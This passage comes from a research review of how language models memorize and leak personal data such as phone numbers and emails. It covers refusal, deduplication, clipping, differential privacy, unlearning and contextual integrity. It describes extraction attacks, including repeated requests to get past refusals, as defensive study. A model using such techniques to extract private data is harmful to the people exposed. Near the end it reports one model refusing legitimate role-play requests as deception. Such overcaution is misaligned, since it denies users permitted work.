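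They also asked the models to list any Enron addresses they could, without naming anyone in the prompt. The last column shows how many real addresses were in those lists.

| Model | Recall, before → after | Refusal rate, before → after | Real addresses listed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 86.33% → 81.20% | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 12.88% → 7.30% | 5 → 65 |
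| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 8.78% → 8.78% | 50 → 83 |

After the extra training, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three models with 671 billion parameters, revealed 74 of the 200 addresses, up from 31. Its refusal rate didn't change, and it answered more than 91% of requests both before and after. Before the training, then, far more addresses stayed private because the model answered wrongly than because it refused.

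A refusal rate measures only A, while leakage is A × R. If A stays at 91% and the model's answers become more accurate, leakage rises but the refusal rate doesn't change. The two Qwen models refused slightly less often after training, but not by enough to explain the rise in leakage. Qwen3-8B's answer rate rose by a factor of about 1.4, while its leakage rose tenfold, from one address to ten. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's answer rate rose by a factor of about 1.1 and its leakage by a factor of about 2.7. These comparisons are approximate because refusal is measured per reply and recall per person over ten replies.

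Even a constant refusal rate can hide a change in who is protected, because a model could start answering questions about some people and start refusing questions about others. The measured rate is also uncertain, because Zhang and Mireshghallah searched replies for a fixed list of phrases such as "I cannot" and would have missed refusals worded differently.

The models recalled none of the invented addresses at any point in training. This shows that they weren't producing correct addresses by accident, but it is a weak test of guessing, because the invented addresses combined a fragment of a name with a two-digit number, which a model would almost never guess. Some of the 200 real addresses may have been easier to guess. For example, an address that used a nickname, such as bill.smith for William Smith, would have passed the filter.

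DeepSeek-V3.1's lists of addresses also contained more real addresses after training, while the share that were real barely changed, from 82.0% to 82.2%. Luo and colleagues had found almost no leakage in a similar test, in which their models generated personal details without any information about a target. The few real details they found didn't overlap with those they had recovered using more specific prompts, and many outputs were generic contact details or placeholders. The results may differ because DeepSeek-V3.1 has about fifty times as many parameters as Luo and colleagues' largest model, and because Zhang and Mireshghallah's request mentioned Enron, which reveals the domain.

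The reported results come from the point in training at which each model's recall was highest, which probably makes the increase look larger than it would at a typical point. The paper describes the training data as free of personal information, but this is true only under a narrow definition, since one of the questions it quotes asks for a named person's date of birth. Training a model to answer such questions may also make it better at recalling other facts about named people, including their email addresses.

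Zhang and Mireshghallah did not divide their results by frequency, so we don't know whether the newly revealed addresses were rare or common. Addresses that a model revealed before the training can't have contributed to the increase. If those were mostly common, many of the new ones were probably rarer. Harmless training could then reduce the protection that rare data gets from being hard to recall without changing the refusal rate, though nobody has tested this.

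### Two newer tests that come close

In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) trained models to withhold 100 made-up identifiers and varied how often the identifiers appeared in the training data. Thirty-three appeared in one training pair each, 33 in five pairs and 34 in ten. In every pair, the preferred reply withheld the identifier and the rejected reply revealed it.

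Yang and colleagues trained two small Gemma models on these pairs with direct preference optimization and measured how probable the hidden part of each identifier was. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the average log-probability per token was −7.3 without the privacy pairs and −12.6 with all of them. The probability of a typical token therefore fell from about 1 in 1,550 to 1 in 300,000. They describe this score as an indirect signal of memorization, not a test of extraction.

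The experiment can't show whether refusal protects rare and common data equally. The models had never been trained on text that taught them the identifiers, so they had no memorized identifiers to withhold. In the experiment, an identifier that appeared ten times gave the model ten chances to learn to withhold it, whereas Colin's fifty copies give a model fifty chances to learn his number. Yang and colleagues' score also averages the three frequency levels, which hides any difference between them.

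Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, trained models to refuse requests for particular people's birthdays, email addresses and home addresses. This stopped every leak in response to ordinary requests in three small models, but badly damaged them. Llama 3.2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 0.71 to 0.02. Ha and colleagues think refusal training made the model more likely to reject prompts in general. A model that refuses nearly everything protects rare and common data equally well, but few people would want to use it. The training included no examples of questions the model should still answer. Such examples might have limited the damage.

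Ha and colleagues' method, Whiteout, replaces a person's real detail with a false one through further training. In tests on Llama 3.2, details that the model had learned from many more examples took more replacement examples to overwrite. Five were enough for a detail learned from 25 examples, while details learned from 100 to 1,000 examples needed ten and those learned from 10,000 needed 100.

Refusal training might also need more examples to protect common data, but Ha and colleagues didn't vary frequency in their refusal tests. Their lowest count was 25, so the results don't cover anyone in Ruth's position.

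### A hypothetical 90% refusal rate

Measured extraction rates can show what would happen if a model refused equally often at every frequency. Noor and colleagues' LLaMA-3.2-1B recalled 16.4% of the details that appeared five times in its fine-tuning data and 64.4% of those that appeared ten times. The model had no refusal training for these details. Suppose its developer could make it refuse 90% of requests at each frequency without changing what it recalls when it answers.

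| Hypothetical outcome | Five copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage without refusal (measured) | 16.4% | 64.4% |
| Leakage after one request, with 90% refusal | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| Leakage after ten requests, if each has a new 10% chance of an answer | 10.7% | 41.9% |
| Leakage after ten requests, if the model always refuses the same 90% of people | 1.6% | 6.4% |

Details with ten copies remain about four times as exposed as those with five. The model would have to refuse about 97.5% of requests for the ten-copy details to reduce their leakage to 1.6%.

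Repeated requests could undo most of the protection. If the model refuses each request independently with 90% probability, a stranger has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65). The rows for ten requests assume that, when the model answers, it gives each person's detail either always correctly or always incorrectly. Under that assumption, leakage rises towards 16.4% and 64.4% as the stranger keeps asking. Testing with one request per person can't distinguish this model from one that always refuses for the same people.

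Real refusal is probably somewhere in between. With five direct requests, Li and colleagues obtained the addresses of seven people whose addresses ChatGPT had withheld the first time, but they never got the correct address for the other 81.

Both groups in this example are more common than details seen only once. LLaMA-3.2-1B recalled none of its single-copy details in this set of runs, so the refusal rate would have made no measurable difference to their leakage. If a developer reported that none of those details leaked with refusal switched on, that would not show that refusal had protected them.

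### The missing experiment

A direct test would put the same canaries into training at several frequencies, then compare models with and without refusal training. Because a canary can have only one count in a given model, researchers could divide the canaries into seven groups and train seven models, giving each group a different count (0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 copies) in each model. Every canary would then appear at every count, so differences between canaries couldn't explain the results. Noor and colleagues used the same idea on a smaller scale with Gemma-2-2B.

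Phone numbers would be the best main test, and the group with zero copies would show how often a model guesses a number correctly without having seen it. Email addresses could form a separate test, with the same mix of domains and naming patterns for each number of copies. Li and colleagues' comparison lacked this balance.

The researchers should also vary the frequency of the person's name independently of the frequency of the number. Some names could appear often in other text but only once beside a phone number, as might happen if a film star's private number leaked. This would show whether a familiar name makes the model more likely to answer, even when the number is rare.

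Next, they would make two copies of each model and train both as chat assistants. One copy would also get refusal training, while the other would get the same amount of training on unrelated examples. The refusal examples would have to involve people outside the canary set. Otherwise the models could learn to withhold particular canaries, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and the test wouldn't show how well refusal protects people the developer never singled out. A third comparison could use a privacy prompt instead of refusal training.

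Researchers could reduce the work by starting from the models that Wei and colleagues have released with their data and code. These models were trained on fictional biographies, each repeated a known number of times, but they would still need training as assistants before anyone could test refusal. Each biography also has only one repetition count in a given model, so comparing counts within that model would mean comparing different people.

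For every request, the researchers would record whether the model responded with a privacy refusal, "I don't know", a wrong number or the right number. They would also need to test the model after overcoming its refusal, because a model that refuses almost every request gives too few answers to measure recall. Comparing those results with results from models that had no refusal training would show whether the training changed what the model can recall or only how often it answers.

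The test should include both single and repeated requests. In Noor and colleagues' models without refusal training, ten random samples sometimes found fewer canaries than one greedy output. In Gemma-3-1B, greedy decoding found 61.7% of the canaries at fifty copies, while ten samples found 52.9%. Repetition could matter much more in a model that refuses, because every new request is another chance to get an answer. The researchers would therefore have to report how many people's data each model exposed after one, five and ten attempts, as well as the average leakage per request.

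The experiment would also need many more canaries than earlier studies used. If refusal reduced leakage from 16.4% to about 1.6%, as in the hypothetical example, researchers would expect about three leaks from 200 canaries. Three leaks are compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 4.3%, so the reduction could be between 74% and 98%. With 2,000 canaries at each count, that range would narrow to about 86% to 93%, precise enough to detect a fairly modest difference between rare and common data.

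Leakage of details that appear only once would be the hardest to measure. If a model without refusal training recalls none of them, no experiment can show how much refusal reduces their leakage. The researchers would have to choose a model and training settings that produce some recall from a single copy. Noor and colleagues' Gemma-3-1B showed such recall under some settings, but the amount varied so much between training runs that each condition would need several runs.

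## How protections applied in training treat rare and common data

Refusal leaves Colin Marsh's number in the weights, so it protects him only while the model keeps refusing. A developer can also try to stop the model from memorizing the number, or try to remove it afterwards. These defenses mainly lower the recall rate, R, whereas refusal lowers the answer rate, A. Most of them affect rare and common data very differently.

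### Removing repeated text

Deduplication means deleting repeated text before training. Most web datasets already contain only one copy of identical pages, but the same paragraph or advertisement can still appear on many pages. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used two methods to remove more of the repetition. Exact-substring removal deletes repeats of any run of 50 tokens. Near-duplicate removal compares whole documents and deletes those that are almost the same as another.

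To measure the effect of removing exact duplicates from training data, Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each of two 1.5-billion-parameter models. The model trained on the ordinary dataset reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, while the one trained on the deduplicated version reproduced 68,090, about one-twentieth as many. Lee and colleagues found that deduplication did not make models worse at predicting text.

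Deduplication directly protects only common data. If fifty copies of one page contain Colin's number, deduplication can reduce them to one, which leaves him about as exposed as Ruth Feld. Ruth's number already appears only once, so there are no duplicates to remove. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that deduplication mostly didn't affect the documents with the highest counterfactual memorization.

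Deduplication could even leave Ruth slightly more exposed, because a developer may train for longer on the smaller dataset. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) compared the ordinary Pythia models with versions trained for 1.5 epochs on deduplicated data. The deduplicated versions memorized only slightly less, and the researchers suggest that the extra half epoch may have offset some of the benefit of deduplication. About half of the details that appeared only once in the data would have been used in training twice.

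Deduplication may also do little to protect Colin, whose number appears in fifty different emails. His signature is perhaps 20 tokens long, too short for a 50-token filter to catch, and the messages above it differ too much for the emails to count as near-duplicates. If a club newsletter also prints his number, neither method will connect it with the emails, because both detect repeated passages and a person's details can recur without a long passage around them being repeated.

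Removing exact duplicates can miss copies that differ even slightly. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with ten slightly different versions of a test passage in the training data. Changing four tokens in each version lowered the score of a membership test only from 0.90 to 0.87. With the changes spread evenly through the passage, a 50-token filter would have missed the copies.

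Carlini and colleagues found that deduplicating the training data reduced memorization of text that had up to about 100 copies in the original dataset, but didn't help with text that had more. One possible reason is that the most repeated text also had the most near-duplicates for deduplication to miss.

### Limiting the effect of each example

Gradient clipping limits how far any one training example can move the weights. If g is the gradient for one example and C is the limit, the training algorithm replaces g with

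g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The formula leaves a gradient shorter than C unchanged and shrinks a longer one to length C.

The clipping limit applies to each copy separately, so fifty copies of Colin's number can still move the weights up to fifty times as far as one copy. Clipping can therefore slow the model's learning of a repeated detail without preventing it. Noor and colleagues tested this by repeating their canary experiment with C = 1. The table shows the share of canaries extracted with and without clipping.

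| Model | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.4% → 0.0% | 64.4% → 2.2% | 94.7% → 38.7% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 46.9% → 5.1% | 88.1% → 40.8% | 94.0% → 93.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 1.1% → 0.3% | 7.7% → 5.7% | 61.7% → 83.3% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 6.3% → 0.3% | 45.8% → 45.0% |

With clipping, LLaMA-3.2-1B leaked almost none of the details with ten copies but all of those with fifty. In Gemma-2-2B, clipping cut extraction by 96% at two copies, 89% at five, 54% at ten and 1% at twenty. Clipping therefore protected rarer data more, at least in Gemma-2-2B, whereas refusing 90% of requests at every frequency would cut leakage by the same proportion throughout. Clipping's effect on details with a single copy is hard to judge, because almost none of them leaked even without it.

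Clipping increased extraction from Gemma-3-1B for data that appeared fifty times in training, and the increase was large compared with the variation between the three training runs. Clipping may have helped this model learn in general, since its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI test) rose from 74.6% to 78.3%. But LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy also rose, while extraction from it fell or stayed the same at every frequency, so better learning can't be the whole explanation.

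### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Developers usually achieve it with an algorithm called DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and then adds random noise. A training algorithm M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set of outcomes O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

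Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. Suppose a model trained without Ruth's page has a 1 in 10 billion chance of giving her number when asked once. With ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the values Noor and colleagues used, training on her page can raise that chance to at most 148 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 100,000.

This guarantee covers one record. If a detail appears in k records, one can remove them one at a time and apply the definition at each step. Write P₀ for the chance of the outcome with all the records in place and Pₖ for the chance with all k removed. Then

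P₀ ≤ e^(kε) × Pₖ + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

The guarantee for the whole group therefore has a privacy parameter of kε and a much larger δ. The table applies this formula to the same phone number. The last column uses the values for VaultGemma, a model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy.

| Records containing the number | Limit with ε = 5, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Limit with ε = 2, δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
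|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 160 million |
| 3 | 1 in 4.5 | 1 in 21 million |
| 7 | none | 1 in 7,000 |
| 10 | none | 1 in 18 |
| 50 | none | none |

"None" means the formula gives a value above 100%, which rules nothing out. With the weaker settings, this happens at four records. Repeated passes over the data don't weaken the guarantee in this way because the calculation of ε already includes them.

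Lukas and colleagues say the underlying problem is that the person who contributed a record may not be the person it is about. If several people write about Jane Doe's cancer diagnosis, differential privacy can hide whether any one of them contributed a message, but the model still learns the diagnosis from all of them. Kandpal and colleagues conclude that developers who train with differential privacy still need to deduplicate their data.

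### What the noise does in practice

Protection in the experiments was much stronger than the formal guarantee. With ε = 5, Noor and colleagues extracted none of their canaries in 9,600 tests across the four models. Sampling ten random outputs per canary also revealed none. For canaries repeated fifty times, the formal guarantee would allow every one to leak.

The bound and the result differ partly because the guarantee must hold for every possible dataset and attacker, including one who can inspect the weights and already knows all the other records, while Noor and colleagues tried two ways of querying the models. They also had only 80 canaries with fifty copies each, so the true extraction rate for details repeated that often could be as high as about 4% in any one model.

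Another reason is that the noise hindered learning in general. LLaMA-3.2-1B's MNLI accuracy was 80.7% with clipping alone and 47.4% with noise added. VaultGemma-1B's fell from 63.9% to 32.4%, about the same as guessing at random among the three possible answers. A model that learns so little about its task is likely to learn little about the canaries too.

However, the models could stop leaking canaries and remain useful. In the separate runs with settings chosen for each model, Gemma-2-2B scored 79.2% on MNLI with ε = 5, compared with 87.2% without privacy protection. The protected model revealed none of the canaries with one, ten or fifty copies, while the unprotected version revealed 7.4%, 94.4% and 97.5%, respectively. These runs also give the best evidence on rare data. Gemma-3-1B revealed an average of 29.8% of single-copy canaries without protection and none with it.

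Lukas and colleagues still found leaks when they fine-tuned GPT-2 models on court cases with differential privacy (ε = 8). They generated about four million tokens from each model and searched them for personal details from the training data. The largest model they tested this way output 23% of the details when trained without differential privacy and about 3% when trained with it. Differential privacy cut extraction to roughly a tenth, however often the details were repeated in the training data. The private models never output details that occurred only once, which the unprotected models sometimes did.

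If a protection cuts leakage to a tenth for rare and common details alike, most of the remaining leakage concerns common details, as it does when a model refuses 90% of requests. Some of this leakage may be guesswork. In models trained on Enron emails, differential privacy stopped every leak of a phone number but not every leak of an email address, and email addresses are easier to guess because they often contain the owner's name.

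Strong noise can prevent a model from learning common facts as well as rare ones. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. With ε of 13 or less, it learned none, including those that appeared 60 times per epoch, or 900 times in all. They tested only five facts at each frequency, but the result shows that training can add enough noise to keep a model from learning repeated details even when the formal guarantee is too weak to protect them.

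The noise added in differentially private training hinders the learning of useful rare facts as well as equally rare private data, such as a phone number. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyzed this effect in small image classifiers in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*. In their theory, the classifier learns a feature shared by a whole class because every example that contains it reinforces it, which can outweigh the noise. The classifier may fail to memorize a pattern peculiar to one example because only that example reinforces it.

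They then trained classifiers on two standard image collections, with and without differential privacy (ε = 8). The classifiers trained without it were almost equally accurate on typical and unusual images, but those trained with it were clearly less accurate on the unusual ones. "Rare" here means unusual in appearance rather than low in count, and the experiments did not involve language. The results still support the idea that differential privacy protects Ruth's number by the same mechanism that makes a model worse at handling unusual examples.

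### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1-billion-parameter model as the largest with public weights trained from the start with differential privacy. The guarantee, with ε of at most 2, applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers cut documents into these sequences or packed several documents into one, and they state that two copies of the same sequence count as separate units.

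The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a whole document, let alone a person. The developers also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. The choir page with Ruth's number could therefore appear in seven sequences. That would weaken her limit from about 1 in 1.2 billion to 1 in 7,000, which is still strong protection. Colin's number could appear in fifty sequences before any resampling, well above the twelve at which the limit disappears. Several mentions of his number within one sequence would count only once.

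VaultGemma's developers tested for memorization by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. They found no memorization, even when they counted near matches, while every ordinary Gemma model showed some. But they didn't sort the passages by frequency, and they drew the sample evenly from different sources, so it may have contained few highly repeated passages. The test also only counted matches much longer than a phone number.

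VaultGemma is less factually accurate than ordinary models of its size. It scored 11.2% on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B. When Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles on recent scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct according to an automated check, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although its training data predated the articles.

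The guarantee also covers only the data used in pretraining. It did not stop VaultGemma from revealing canaries that Noor and colleagues added in non-private fine-tuning. Likewise, private fine-tuning does not erase personal data that a model memorized in pretraining.

### Removing data after training

The surest way to make a model unlearn records is to retrain it without them, but this is usually too expensive. Gradient ascent, a common shortcut, adjusts the model's weights to make the unwanted text less probable.

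Wei, Li and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one that trained the Hubble models) tested whether such methods work as well for rare identifiers in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*. They used the area codes in Enron emails, where Houston's 713 appears 135,307 times and Allentown's 484 appears once. They trained one model on a dataset that included a random set of emails, and another on the same dataset with the area code in each of those emails changed to 484. They used several unlearning methods to remove those emails from both models. Because nothing else differed, any gap in the results had to come from the area code.

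They measured leakage with membership inference. Their score is

(AUROC after unlearning − AUROC after retraining) / AUROC after retraining,

where both AUROC figures show how well the test separates the removed emails from emails the model never saw. A score of zero means that unlearning worked as well as retraining. In most combinations of method, model, dataset and membership test, the emails with the rare code had scores at least 20% higher. The same was true when the researchers removed real emails with the rarest codes.

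In GPT-2, for example, the random emails scored 0.190 before unlearning, and the versions with the rare code scored 0.283, which is 49% higher. Gradient ascent removed about half of the trace in both cases, leaving scores of 0.089 and 0.140. The second score is 57% higher than the first, but most of that gap existed before unlearning.

In Llama-2 7B, however, gradient ascent went too far and made the removed emails look less familiar than they would to a retrained model. By one test, this error was larger for the random emails than for those with the rare code.

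These results provide little evidence about whether a stranger could obtain Ruth's number, because the researchers tested for membership in the training data, not extraction. The researchers had also put the code 484 into about 100 emails for the GPT-2 test, so it was no longer unique in the altered dataset. The experiment is better evidence that unusual values leave strong traces than that details seen once are hard to remove.

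Common facts appear harder to remove when researchers test whether the model can still produce them. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small GPT-2 models on invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as the others. They then used gradient ascent to make the smallest model forget people's employers. Its accuracy on direct questions fell below 20% for both groups. When they instead gave it the start of a biography to complete, it retained about 20 percentage points more accuracy on the common biographies than on the others. They found a similar pattern with real facts in OLMo-7B. Ha and colleagues similarly found that common details took more false replacements to overwrite.

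Krishnan and colleagues also trained the small model to answer "I don't know", a simple form of refusal training. The model could still complete at least 98% of the details in both the more common and the less common biographies afterwards. The training hid both kinds of data from people who asked questions, but removed almost none of it. Even the less common biographies were far from rare in Ruth's sense, because the model saw them repeatedly over 100 epochs of training.

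### Where these defenses and refusal complement each other

A defense that lowers R, the share of canaries the model can recall, can make up for imperfect refusal. With clipping, LLaMA-3.2-1B revealed 2.2% of the canaries with ten copies. If refusal then stopped 90% of requests without changing what the model recalled, leakage would fall to about 0.2%. Clipping made no difference at fifty copies, so the same refusal rate would leave leakage at 10%. Repeated requests might raise that figure towards 100%, but they couldn't extract much more than 2.2% at ten copies.

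These figures are based on the assumption that the two defenses don't interfere with each other, which Noor and colleagues did not test. Still, going by these figures, the defenses seem to suit different data. Differential privacy offers its strongest guarantee for details in one or a few records, and it still works if someone gets past the model's refusals or downloads its weights. Refusal is most useful for common details, because the formal guarantee fails for them and they account for most of the remaining leakage.

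Refusing to give out private addresses can protect people whether a model has memorized their addresses or can only guess them from a company's naming pattern. Differential privacy does nothing to prevent such guesses.

Differential privacy creates another need for refusals. Ramesh and colleagues found that models trained this way often stated false facts in place of ones they had failed to learn. Someone who asked such a model for one person's phone number might get someone else's. Training the model to say "I don't know" might prevent this, but Ramesh and colleagues did not test it.

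Lukas and colleagues suggest another combination, using differential privacy and deleting only the personal details it leaves exposed, such as those that occur many times, with the help of a detection tool. This would preserve more of the training text than deleting every name and number. But detection tools miss some details. One found 97% of the names in clinical notes but only 80% of the care unit numbers.

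Colin's fifty signatures are identical, so a tool that misses one may miss them all. His number would then still appear fifty times, and he would have to rely on the model to refuse. If the tool instead missed each signature independently 3% of the time, only one or two would remain, and he would be nearly as well protected as Ruth.

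## Why frequency does not settle whether a fact may be shared

Deduplication helps most with details that have many copies, and differential privacy gives its strongest guarantee for details that have few. Neither depends on whether the person asking should have the detail. Colin Marsh's number could have fifty copies, and it could still be wrong to share it with a stranger. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why.

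### Privacy as appropriate flow

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people gather and pass on information. These norms are shared rules, which may be laws or just common understandings. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy. Doctors, schools and banks need information about people, and privacy is intact as long as that information flows appropriately.

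Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence" or "as required by law". Suppose Ruth Feld tells her doctor that she has epilepsy, and her employer later asks the doctor about her health.

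| Parameter | Ruth tells her doctor | The employer asks the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ruth | Ruth |
| Sender | Ruth | The doctor |
| Recipient | The doctor | The employer |
| Type of information | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | On request, without Ruth's consent |

The diagnosis is the same in both columns, but only the first flow fits the norms of medicine. The doctor could also properly tell a specialist who was treating Ruth, so a new recipient isn't always a problem. Consent isn't always decisive either. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) treats the subject's control as one transmission principle among many and argues that no single parameter can define what people expect of privacy. In her example, a mortgage applicant signs a waiver that lets a bank obtain a credit report. The same waiver wouldn't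 entitle the applicant's landlord to see it.

Existing norms can be bad, so the theory also needs a way to evaluate them. Nissenbaum considers the interests of the people affected, then wider ethical and political values, then the purposes of the setting. The last step matters most in Ruth's case. Her employer has an interest in hiring healthy staff and she has an interest in keeping her job, and people could argue indefinitely about which matters more. But patients who expect their diagnoses to reach employers may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning can count against a patient, for example by supporting the reporting of a contagious disease to public health officials.

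Nissenbaum presumes in favor of established norms until this evaluation shows otherwise. She accepts that critics may call this naive, since norms often become established because they suit the powerful. She hopes the evaluation will expose such cases.

The number of copies isn't one of the five parameters. If hackers posted the doctor's notes on forty websites, the employer could find Ruth's diagnosis more easily but would have no more right to it. One more disclosure might then add less harm. That is a reason to worry less about it, but it doesn't make the flow appropriate.

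### Repeated secrets and public facts that appear once

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, apply the theory to training data. They point out that repeating private information doesn't make it less private. Hundreds of employees may share a company credit card number that outsiders should never see. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore shell companies, for over a year before publishing. A model trained on their emails could have learned the names of suspects and sources from many different messages. Brown and colleagues conclude that no number of people, k, is large enough to make a fact they share safe to treat as non-sensitive.

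Rarely seen information can also be meant for sharing. A new councillor's office number may appear only on the council's website, although the councillor wants every resident to have it. A model that went by frequency alone would be more likely to withhold that number than the company's credit card number.

Frequency can still be weak evidence that a fact is public. A birth date printed in fifty unrelated newspapers is more likely to be public knowledge than one in a single private email. The difference comes from where the copies are, since fifty emails within one family would not suggest that the date is public. Brown and colleagues' examples rule out a safe frequency threshold, but they don't show that frequency is useless when combined with other information.

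Public access doesn't settle whether a fact may be shared either. Brown and colleagues distinguish publicly accessible data from data that someone intended for the public. One of their examples is a developer who posted a name, address and phone number as contact information on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Researchers later extracted those details from a language model. Similarly, Ruth's number was for the choir, and the number in Colin's signature was for people who might want to discuss the mailing list's business, but the archive made Colin's available to everyone else.

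Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, found many such cases in CommonPool, a web-scraped dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. It contained credit card and passport numbers and, by their estimate, at least 136,000 images of résumés. They also describe a person who found their own leaked medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind. One of LAION-5B's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. These datasets train image models, but they come from the same web that language models learn from.

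### The argument against deduplication and per-record guarantees

Deduplication would do little to help the journalists, because their messages discussed the same secret in different words. Even if it removed all but one copy of a source's name, that copy would still be somewhere it should not be.

Like Lukas and colleagues, Brown and colleagues object that differential privacy protects records, while a person's secret can appear in records that other people wrote. Treating everything one person writes as a single record doesn't solve this. In one of the Enron emails, an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. Even if she had withheld everything she wrote, her number would still be in that email.

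They add that a secret may be just as sensitive when it appears in many people's records, where the guarantee is weakest. This is a strong argument against relying on the guarantee but a weaker one against the method, because actual leakage is usually below the formal limit, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. The method may also be too strict with the councillor's office number, preventing a model from learning it because so few records contain it.

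Brown and colleagues propose training models only on text that people intended for the public. That would deal with the problem at its source and protect both Ruth and Colin. But they admit that it is hard to separate such text from everything else online, and to do so a developer would need the same knowledge of context that they think models lack.

### What a model can weigh when someone asks

Brown and colleagues point out that people keep secrets by judging when to share them, not by failing to remember them. Refusal is closer to this than any defense applied in training. Differential privacy takes effect before anyone makes a request, so it can't distinguish Ruth's doctor from her employer. A model that is about to answer can at least take into account the kind of detail, the stated purpose and what the conversation reveals about the person asking.

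A model often has too little context to judge whether a fact may be shared. It may have memorized Ruth's name and number without any usable trace of the choir, its contact list or the people the list was for, so the sender and the transmission principle are missing. It also has only the user's word for who the recipient is, so a request from a new alto looks the same as one from a stalker who claims to be a new alto.

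Asking for proof of identity may not prevent someone from obtaining personal data under false pretenses. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated a scammer who posed as an immigration officer and asked a woman for her social security number. She asked for an official way to check his identity. He replied that public channels couldn't confirm the review of her case and that she needed to give the number to enter a secure portal. After he warned that delay threatened her immigration status, she gave him the number. A language model played each part, so the model playing the woman was deceived in much the way a chatbot could be.

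If a model can't tell proper requests from improper ones, it will refuse both at the same rate. Refusing 90% of requests for Ruth's number would block 90% of requests from altos as well as 90% of those from stalkers. Developers reduce the problem with rules based on the kind of detail and the person's public role, but these rules can't give the model the facts it lacks about the user.

Refusing everyone who asks for a private phone number is probably a less harmful mistake than giving it to everyone. The alto can ask the choir's secretary instead, but Ruth can't take her number back once a stalker has it. The case for refusing is much weaker for the councillor's office number, since almost any resident may properly have it.

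### How well models judge

Ebead and colleagues' main experiment tested whether models can tell proper requests from improper ones. One model played a person with private information, and another played someone who wanted it. The information consisted of bank account numbers, home addresses and national identifiers such as social security numbers. In the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash played both parts. In other runs, the person with the information had memories that made them trusting or skeptical. The table shows how many of the 27 conversations in each situation ended with that person sharing the information.

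| Situation | Proper response | Baseline | Trusting | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information not needed, asker has no relevant role | Withhold | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Information not needed, asker has a relevant role elsewhere | Withhold | 2 | 24 | 3 |
| Information needed, but by someone other than the asker | Withhold | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| Information needed by the asker | Share | 27 | 27 | 22 |

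The baseline did worst when a real process required the information but the wrong person asked for it. In one scenario, a billing office needed a student's bank details to pay a refund, and a fellow student asked for them. The skeptical version gave fewer details to the wrong people in this situation, but it also withheld them from the right person five times.

Across all four situations, the baseline responded properly in 90 of 108 conversations and Llama 4 Maverick in 76. Refusing every time would have been right in 81, five more than Llama 4 Maverick. These totals depend on the mix of situations and count a leak and a needless refusal as equally bad. Each row also covers only nine scenarios, repeated three times, and the activities differ between rows, so the results don't isolate the effect of the asker's role.

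Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to play the characters at all. It described even a university's legitimate request for a student's bank details as an attempt to get personal information by deception.

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested a more everyday task: writing messages for a user whose details the model has in memory. They invented ten users with an average of 147 details each and paired them with tasks such as writing to a doctor, a landlord or a financial adviser. A violation meant that the model revealed a detail in at least one of its five responses to a task where that detail was inappropriate. Completeness was the average share of necessary details that the model included.

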